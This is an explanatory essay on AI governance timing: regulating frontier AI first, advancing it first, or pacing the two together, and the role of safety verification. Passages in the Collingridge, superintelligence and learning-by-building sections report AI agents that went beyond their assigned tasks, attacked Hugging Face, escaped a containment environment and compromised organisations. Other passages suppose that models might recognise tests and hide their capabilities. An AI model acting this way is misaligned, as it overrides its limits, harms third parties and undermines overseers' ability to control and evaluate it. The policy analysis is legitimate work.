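# Whether to regulate AI first or advance it first, and where safety verification fits

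## What regulating first and advancing first mean

Much of the debate over how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether regulation or development should come first. Some people want governments to put binding rules in place before AI systems become more capable. Others want developers to go ahead and legislators to respond once they can see what goes wrong. Still others want the rules and the capabilities to grow together. "Capability" here means what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what its developer allows it to do.

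The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a legal file and answer chemistry questions, though nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. This breadth is much of what makes it hard to regulate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a system that writes working code can also help someone write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Doctors, researchers and teachers put the same abilities to good use, so a rule that holds a model back also gives up some of those benefits.

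### Four points at which a rule can apply

Regulating "first" can mean at least four things: setting a rule before a model is trained, before the company that made it uses it internally, before it is released to the public, or before it first causes serious harm. More than a year can separate the earliest of these events from the latest.

Whether a law on AI counts as early or late depends on which risk someone is worried about. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January. By May it is good enough for the company's own engineers to use it to write code and help design the next model. The company starts selling access to the public in September, and the following March a criminal group uses the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. If a law on frontier models takes effect in the July before the public release, people worried about criminals among the paying customers will call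 it early, because it arrives two months before the first customer. People worried about thieves copying the model from the company's servers, or about what the model does inside the company's own systems, will call it late. So will people worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors (in the full form, without human involvement), because the engineers have been using the model to help design its successor since May.

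The evidence available to a regulator also changes from month to month. In January there is no model to test, so the regulator has only the developer's plans, the amount of computing power the developer means to use and the record of earlier models. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. In May the model exists, but only its developer can see it. Around September outsiders may get to test it, and whether the release can be reversed depends on its form. A company that sells access over the internet can withdraw the model, but one that publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. Release is therefore the last point at which a rule can keep an open-weight model out of circulation. By March the regulator has excellent evidence, but the hospitals have already shut.

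In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed starting the checks before release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal would require companies to assess risk each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block training runs and internal uses as well as releases.

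A real law can also be both early and late. On 25 November 2022, China issued rules requiring providers of "deep synthesis" services to disclose and label synthetic content. Five days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, treats this as a case of rapid obsolescence, because the rules did not fit a product that the public took up at once, and the Chinese regulator brought in new measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. China regulated before ChatGPT was released but after the model was trained, since OpenAI must already have had it. The EU AI Act, which legislators adopted in June 2024, is also both early and late, because it came after ChatGPT but before any of the frontier models of late 2026. The Chinese case may not count against early rules, since a regulator who expects to be partly wrong might well plan to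 revise them within a year.

### Rules before and after the fact, and three positions

Rules before the fact are duties that a developer must meet before it trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Rules after the fact impose liability and penalties once harm has occurred. For the invented model, a rule before the fact might require the developer to show a regulator in August that the model will not help strangers break into hospital networks. Under a rule after the fact, the hospitals sue in April and a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. The prospect of that lawsuit may well make the developer careful in August, which is how liability can prevent harm, but it works less well where the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

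Amodei rejects the claim that liability alone can ensure safety and asks for "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He often criticizes Anthropic but agrees with Amodei here, arguing that liability alone does not align incentives.

Passing a law early is different from setting rules that apply before the fact, though the two are easily confused. A parliament could pass a liability statute years before any model does harm, which would be an early law whose rules apply after the fact. It could also introduce a licence for new models long after dangerous ones have become common, which would be a late law whose rules apply before the fact. People who say "regulate first" usually mean early laws with rules that apply before the fact.

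With that in hand, three positions come into view.

Regulating first means putting binding duties in force before developers reach the capability that makes those duties necessary. Developers must prove that a model meets the duties, and development waits if nobody can yet do so.

On the capability-first position, developers proceed under existing law, including liability, and legislators write AI-specific rules once there is harm or solid evidence of it. The burden of proof is on whoever wants restrictions. Someone who takes the risks seriously can still hold this position because they think rules written with too little knowledge will be bad.

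The in-step position ties the growth of capability to the growth of safeguards. One way to do this is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place before work continues. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, defends such commitments as a middle way between premature regulation, which could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, and delay, which could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He compares them to the first version of a software product and argues that companies should adopt them while they are still vague and under-justified, notice what fails, and revise them. In his view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework than to complain that it lacks rigour.

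Another instrument is pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow their progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He explained his premise two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern the technology and is not fixed, so extra time helps if they use it well. He favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes the idea, once a model's abilities cross a set threshold, its developer would have to show that it is safe in specified respects before developing it further or putting it into use.

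If rules come first, the developer of the invented model may not start training it in January unless it can already satisfy the regulator. If capability comes first, the hospital shutdown in March prompts the law. If the two advance together, training goes ahead, but if tests in May find that the model can break into hospital networks, the engineers stop using it until the agreed safeguards exist.

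The in-step position can be closer to rules first or to capability first, depending on what safety evidence people can produce, which is a question about verification. If nobody can produce the evidence that a checkpoint demands, the checkpoint works as a ban, and its supporters have in effect adopted rules first. The result is close to capability first, with added paperwork, if developers can pass the checkpoint with brief written assurances.

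### Safety verification and compliance verification

People in this field use "verification" for two activities. Safety verification is producing evidence that a given AI system will not cause unacceptable harm, and compliance verification is producing evidence that a developer or state is keeping to a rule or agreement.

One example of safety verification is testing, before release, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. This is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The results can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

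As an example of compliance verification, suppose the developer of the invented model has promised that no engineer will use it before the company has finished its safety tests. An outside assessor reads the access logs to check whether anyone did. The assessor may be able to settle that question completely without learning anything about whether the model is dangerous. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee, would do much of this work. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would also help assess the models themselves, so one team may carry out both activities. The activities are still different, because a company can follow every rule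 and release a dangerous model if the rules required the wrong tests, or break its promises and happen to release a safe one.

Asking whether rules or capabilities should come first leaves out working safety tests, which may have to come before the rules. Consider a rule that developers must show a model to be safe before releasing it. If no test can show this, a strict regulator will approve nothing and a lenient one will approve any model submitted with a long enough report. Mowshowitz worries about the lenient case, because he does not see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI policy framework, makes a related criticism. It argues that the framework's obligations read as a list but form a sequence with unstated prerequisites,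 and that this affects the most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks.

Compliance verification matters for a different reason, which is that companies and countries compete. Suppose two of them would each accept a limit if the other kept to it. If neither can check whether the other complies, one that keeps to the limit may fall behind one that doesn't, so both have reason to delay the limit until after they have advanced. Better verification could allow them to adopt it earlier, even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous AI is.

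Advancing first only postpones the need for safety verification. A legislator who waits for harm before regulating will still need tests that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones and inspectors who can find out what companies do, and may need them in a hurry.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The problem of when to regulate a technology is older than AI. Its best-known statement comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology who wrote *The social control of technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people seldom know about a technology's bad effects while they can still change it. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harms to justify controlling the technology. By the time the harms are plain, control has become costly and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018)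 quotes one half of his formula: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

A technology gets harder to change as people and institutions adjust to it and some of them come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, emphasizes the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. For AI, these might be firms that have rebuilt their work around a model, or investors who have paid for data centres. The weights of an open model are a more extreme case, because the developer cannot undo their release even if every constituency wants it to.

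Both sides of the AI debate can use half of the Collingridge dilemma. Not knowing a technology's effects early on seems to support waiting to regulate, while the difficulty of changing it later seems to support acting now. Collingridge himself concluded that people should make decisions they can easily correct if they turn out wrong. That means keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about how to deal with ignorance. Frontier AI relies on giant data centres, so it does not fit his preference for small units well.

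Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in the second edition of an international assessment of AI. More than 100 experts worked on the report, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, and it makes no policy recommendations. The dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Evidence is now robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but researchers still rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. It would therefore be reasonable to want different timing for different risks.

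The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma but differs in what goes wrong when people wait. In Collingridge's dilemma, people who wait learn more about a technology but lose the power to act on what they learn. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with the harm that can occur during the wait, and their argument doesn't depend on AI becoming harder to change. Even a model that its developer could switch off in an afternoon would pose the evidence dilemma if nobody knew whether to switch it off. Conversely, Collingridge's dilemma could arise for a technology that spread over fifty years, with ample time to study it.

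The two dilemmas also differ in the problem an early regulator faces. In Collingridge's account the regulator lacks grounds to act, while in the evidence dilemma the regulator can act but may get stuck with a bad rule. The law then becomes hard to change, much as the technology does for Collingridge.

Evidence about AI can also go out of date. The report by Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025 and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. By September 2026, Amodei was citing an episode in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Policymakers who read the report in February could not have had this evidence. The attack did little tangible damage and does not refute the report's judgement, which concerned something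 much worse.

The evidence dilemma involves a shortage of knowledge, so an obvious remedy is to produce knowledge faster, and some rules can do that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that would generate evidence for research. Someone who thinks most AI rules are premature could still want a reporting duty early, because the case for or against the other rules may depend on what companies report.

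By late 2026 the question of whether to regulate AI first or advance it first had become urgent, because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and Amodei was asking for binding rules while Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Governments disagreed on the answer. In September, according to an overview on the legal news site Mondaq, a British parliamentary committee called for a new AI law and the European Commission planned talks with the main developers on pacing AI development, while President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax and federal regulation in the United States remained unlikely.

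## The case for regulating before capabilities grow

Supporters' reasons for early rules depend on one another and form an argument with four premises.

1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause cannot be undone.
2. Developers do not bear the full cost of the risks they take, and they are in a race.
3. Law-making is slower than the growth of capability.
4. Legislators who wait end up writing rules in a crisis, or against entrenched interests.

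Supporters conclude that governments should bring binding rules into force before developers reach the capabilities that could cause the harm. This conclusion also depends on an often unstated assumption that a rule written now would reduce the risk enough to justify its drawbacks. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject early rules because nobody yet knows what the rules should require.

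### Some harms cannot be undone

Regulators often let companies sell a product and correct mistakes afterwards, as when a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The first premise of the case for early regulation is that AI could cause harms that cannot be undone, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help or, at the extreme, AI systems that people can no longer control.

In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků argues that testing a model before release may come too late to prevent some harms. Even if a developer finds that a new model is dangerous and decides not to release it, someone can still steal it or let it out by accident, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model. The tests can also miss dangers. Other people may add tools to a model that bring out new abilities, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, which Janků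 says could cost as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. He therefore wants states to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

The LLaMA leak was irreversible, but it caused no catastrophe. It is good evidence that models can leak against a developer's wishes, but it provides little information about how bad a leak would be with a more dangerous model.

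An opponent can also reply that delay does permanent harm. If a model would have brought forward a cancer treatment by a year, delaying the model means that some patients die whom the treatment would have saved. Supporters of regulating first therefore can't rely on irreversibility alone, and need a reason to treat irreversible harm from AI differently from irreversible harm from delay.

The usual argument for regulating first is that waiting preserves the option not to go ahead. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of doing permanent damage worth 500. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 90 minus 50, or 40. If waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect but reduce the benefits by a tenth, the expected value of waiting is 81, because nobody would go ahead in the bad case. If the year reveals nothing, the expected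 value falls to 31, because the risk is the same and the benefits are smaller.

So the case for regulating early depends heavily on whether people learn anything while they wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning about a technology in two ways, by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up cannot be reversed, so holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the findings are bad. But some things can be learned only by scaling up, so a regulator who forbids it will never learn them.

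### Developers do not bear the full cost, and they are in a race

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. An expected profit of $20 billion would be enough to justify the release to its shareholders. Everyone else bears the remaining $90 billion of expected loss without having agreed to it.

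Competition adds to the problem, since a company that stops to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Centre for Future Generations article gives the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors.

The race is also the best-known argument against early rules. If one country binds its developers, developers elsewhere may catch up, and the most powerful systems could end up with whoever is least careful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of this reasoning. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Amodei, who now asks for pacing, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development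 would hand power to adversaries.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up AI regulation to get ahead of its rivals. He argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that the lead makes the country safer. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. On the second, he cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. On the third, he argues that a country that removes its own oversight helps to spread the capabilities it fears, including help with biological weapons. In his view, if every country follows this reasoning, all of them become more vulnerable.

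Abiri's first point also weakens the case for a country acting alone. If capabilities spread within months, a dangerous one will soon reach countries without rules, whatever a more careful country does. His evidence on costs is also limited because it comes from environmental standards, which usually let factories keep running. That evidence makes it plausible that developers could publish safety plans or secure their models without falling behind, but it can't show the same for a ban on training. Some rules have survived the race. When China finalised its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the blanket licensing in the earlier draft but kept security assessments.

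Abiri has a good answer to the race objection for duties that impose little burden, but the objection still applies to a prohibition unless rivals accept the same limit. Many supporters of a prohibition agree. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that an American ban must come with an international policy to prevent development elsewhere, and researchers have drafted a treaty against premature superintelligence.

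### Law-making is slower than capability growth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic, in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. If a law's first duties take effect 18 months after it is signed, task length will have doubled 4.5 times at that rate, and models will be able to complete tasks about 23 times as long as when the law was signed.

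Eighteen months is a realistic interval between a legislature passing an AI law and the law taking effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, in June 2025, and the act takes effect in January 2027. The interval from signature is shorter.

The 23-fold figure comes from extrapolating a trend that METR's tests can no longer measure reliably. METR said in May 2026 that it did not trust its measurements above 16 hours with its current set of tasks, and the best models had already reached about that level. Twenty-three times 16 hours is about nine working weeks, and METR's current tasks could not confirm that a model had reached that length. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. At seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the increase over the same 18 months is about six-fold. At 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate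 for the period since 2024, it is about 70-fold. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can work on.

Even at the six-fold figure, legislators would be well behind. But opponents of early rules can use the same figures to argue that a law written for today's models will fit poorly when it takes effect 18 months later, much as China's deep synthesis rules fit ChatGPT poorly after five days.

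One way round this is to write duties that do not mention any particular technique. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) describes the RAISE bill as of June 2025. A company spending at least $100 million on training would have to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could sue for $10 million to $30 million. Critics called the wording vague. Salib replies that open-ended standards have advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions, and that the bill lets companies choose the precautions that hinder them least.

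Such a duty goes out of date more slowly, although the spending threshold could miss dangerous models if training gets much cheaper. But someone still has to decide what counts as appropriate, and if neither the company nor the attorney general can tell whether a safeguard works, the vague wording only leaves that decision to a court instead of the legislature.

### Rules written late

Salib, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, is puzzled by writers who agree that AI could cause mass casualties but oppose each bill to address that danger. They complain about ambiguous terms, overstretched regulators and fines that hurt small firms more. He thinks these complaints are often correct but apply to nearly any law. He also thinks legislators who reject a decent bill will probably get a worse one later, or none. The average AI proposal, he says, is "horrible", and Congress had shown no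 sign of offering a better one.

Abiri's claim that no American state had a law on catastrophic AI risk is now out of date, because New York has enacted RAISE. But opponents came close to blocking such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. Abiri records that Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and that OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow innovation. Companies with more revenue to protect will probably lobby harder, which is the fourth premise's point about entrenched interests.

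A crisis can win attention for a bill that has already been drafted, whether or not the bill is good. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill to ban superintelligence followed these incidents. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September, and a similar bill appeared in the US Congress two weeks later. However, the drafting may not have been hurried. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, wrote the British bill, and he says it had been showing a draft to congressional offices for months.

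A stronger objection is that disasters have sometimes led to good laws. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in the United States. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and few people now want to repeal that requirement. The deaths gave legislators a clear picture of the problem and overcame the industry's resistance to reform.

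Supporters of early rules can accept this example but point out that about 100 people died and the country was still able to pass a law. Learning from a disaster is no longer a reasonable plan if the disaster could kill millions or leave nobody able to legislate. The fourth premise is therefore weakest on its own and depends on the first. Late law can work for harms like the drug deaths, but it comes too late for irreversible catastrophes, even if legislators would have written it well.

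### The Statement on Superintelligence

The strongest form of this position is a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, made that call in its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. It uses the term to mean AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 prominent signatories that day, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

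The signatories want the prohibition to stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". They do not say who would decide when either condition has been met.

The signatories' comments suggest different standards of safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, quotes Bengio as saying that scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misuse or through the system's own aims. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures" and denies that it is a ban in the usual sense. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that anyone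 can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A demonstration that satisfied Russell or Mowshowitz might fall well short of Bengio's standard.

Whatever the standard, the evidence cannot come from tests on a finished superintelligence, because the prohibition forbids building one. Scientists would have to rely on theory and on weaker systems. One possible form of evidence is an argument, based on a system's design, that it could not act against its operators, if hostile experts had tried for years to refute the argument and failed. Another is a long record of correct predictions, made before training, of how each new generation of models would behave. No such record exists, and the incidents of July 2026 surprised the companies whose models caused them. Even a good record might not hold for systems much more capable than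 those it covers.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, raised a related objection soon after the release. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had asked for superintelligence never to be built. The condition "until proven safe" concerned him because he did not see how existing research could proceed under it. If safety research needs access to ever more capable models, the prohibition could block the evidence needed to lift it. He also feared the global body that would have to enforce the prohibition.

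Several people answered Ball, and Mowshowitz, who sided with them, relays the exchange. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the Statement with early calls to ban child labour, whose supporters had not yet defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, which would let ordinary AI research continue. Since the Statement's loudest critics thought superintelligence was years away, he argued that a reasonable version would barely affect development for the next few years. That argument was easier to make in 2025. AI systems now help to build their successors, so even a narrow prohibition might soon restrict work that the leading companies are doing.

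The condition about public support is easier to test, though polls taken so far do not settle it. In the institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent may include people who are undecided or want only mild regulation. A poll of 1,004 likely voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026 found 69 per cent in favour of a conditional prohibition. Both results are evidence that a prohibition would be popular, but neither shows what would persuade the public to lift it. A vote in a legislature or a referendum might be a better test of that.

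Legislators have since tried to turn the idea into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which goes further than the Statement (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. It is unlikely to pass Congress.

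Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting round the human authorities. Defining it by ability avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but an inspector would have to find out whether a system has that ability, preferably without letting it use it. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that might contribute to such a system. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further.

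Some campaigners consider anything weaker than a ban useless. Miotti says that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true only if nobody would use the extra time well. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a ban because no technical solution is in sight and capabilities are far outpacing research on control. Someone more hopeful about that research could accept the same danger and prefer a slowdown.

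### The Asilomar precedent

Supporters of early restraint often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference in California on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until people understood the hazards better. Researchers largely complied, though nobody had yet been hurt.

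About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that looked riskier required stronger physical containment, and some also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The participants agreed that researchers should postpone a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

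Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work before any harm occurs and resume it once they have precautions. It is a weaker precedent for binding law. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none of them, so the main restraint came from scientists' agreement and the conditions on public grants. Frontier AI developers depend on investors and customers for funding, and no funding agency has comparable power over them.

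The biologists could also verify how long a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory and choose the containment accordingly. AI developers can isolate a model on closed computers, but the models that reached Hugging Face in 2026 escaped an environment built to contain them. Nobody knows how to weaken a model so that it stays useful but can't run elsewhere. Asilomar's graded precautions also resemble the in-step position more than the Statement's prohibition. The biologists lifted most of their moratorium within eight months, without waiting for consensus that the technique was safe.

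### The 2023 pause letter

Early restraint is hardest to defend in the case of a March 2023 warning that seems to have been wrong. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, but the leading companies did not pause.

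Koh and Sanguanmoo sympathise with caution about irreversible technology but write that, with hindsight, the letter "seems premature". When they wrote in June 2026, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and scaling them up had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. It did little tangible damage, so it probably doesn't overturn their judgement, but it is the kind of event the signatories feared.

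A supporter of the letter can reply that one good outcome does not refute a precaution. A household that pays for fire insurance and has no fire hasn't made a mistake. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave even odds to the view that continued scaling up to mid-2026 carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster and the view that it carried none. Three years without a disaster should lower their confidence in the first view only from 50 per cent to about 47, because that outcome was likely on both views.

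The reply does not hold for every warning, however. If the first view had been that disaster had an 80 per cent chance of happening, the same three years should lower confidence in that view to about 17 per cent. Those years greatly weaken the case of people who said in 2023 that disaster was likely within a few years, but only slightly weaken the case of those who thought it merely possible.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's other point, about learning, is harder to answer. If researchers learned most about the dangers of advanced models by studying models more powerful than GPT-4, a pause at GPT-4 would have delayed those lessons. The signatories' best answer is that a pause would also have given governments, which had almost no rules for frontier models in 2023, time to write some. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves note that slower scaling can give institutions and safety research time to catch up. Six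 months would probably not have been enough to matter, though, given how long legislators took afterwards.

Early warnings can also do political harm. Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it deeply flawed, but he was glad at first that it existed. He now considers that a mistake. He writes that opponents have for years used the letter to mock anyone who suggests that future AI systems might be dangerous, including people who never wanted a pause.

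## The case for advancing first and regulating later

People who want AI development to go ahead before governments write AI-specific rules usually rely on at least one of five premises.

1. People learn what a technology's harms are, and how to fix them, mainly by building and using it.
2. Delay costs lives and economic growth.
3. Early rules aim at the wrong targets and protect established companies from competition.
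4. Existing law, including liability, can deal with harms as they appear.
5. A country that restrains its own developers loses to a rival that doesn't.

These are five separate reasons to wait to regulate, and hardly anyone defends all of them. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, relies mostly on the argument about learning from use. So do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated what would be lost by delaying AI, though he does not think his estimates settle the policy question. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to rules that protect established companies and would rather enforce existing laws. The Trump administration as a whole emphasises competition with other countries, and called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

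Some of these people would reject each other's premises. Bostrom assumes in his calculations that superintelligence could nearly abolish ageing, while Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain which forecast they believe.

### Learning by building and using

Thierer calls his position "permissionless innovation" and set it out in a 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He also argues that people find most problems and solutions through trial and error, so a policy designed around the worst case prevents a lot of learning as well as a lot of benefit.

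Electric power was in use for years before the US had a national safety code for it. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. In between, faulty wiring started many fires, and insurers and engineers learned from them how to make wiring safer. A legislature trying to write the code in 1880 would have known very little about what to put in it.

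In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also compare AI with electricity. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

The prediction depends on the stages between an invention and its effects. In slides on the same work, Narayanan uses large language models as an example. Researchers invent the models, a company builds a code editor that uses one, individuals start making simple apps with AI, and eventually people may have software that adapts to each of them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and says that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. Regulators may not learn much about a product's harms from these tests either, since the harms depend on who uses the product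 and for what. If each stage takes years, regulators can watch harms develop and respond to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their view that reducing uncertainty should be a major goal of policy, and that resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from shocks, should be the main approach to catastrophic risk. They oppose drastic intervention based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, because such intervention would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

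*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's main inference, that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Effects could arrive gradually at first and then speed up, so a slow start is weak evidence about what comes later. The essay says their policy conclusions may still be right because the West must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks, though Narayanan and Kapoor would not give that reason.

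Developers can learn from building a system without releasing it to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. People learned something important from the attack that they could only have learned by building capable agents, but nobody had to sell those agents to the public first. The need to learn by building is therefore a strong argument against a ban on training, but a much weaker one against a rule that developers must test a model before selling it.

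Learning from use also works best when harms are frequent, visible and limited. Electrical fires were common and easy to see, and most damaged a single building. If a model helped only one terrorist in a decade, regulators would learn almost nothing about that danger from the model's use until the attack.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, more people will die if it is delayed, even though nobody can identify which people they would be.

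In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

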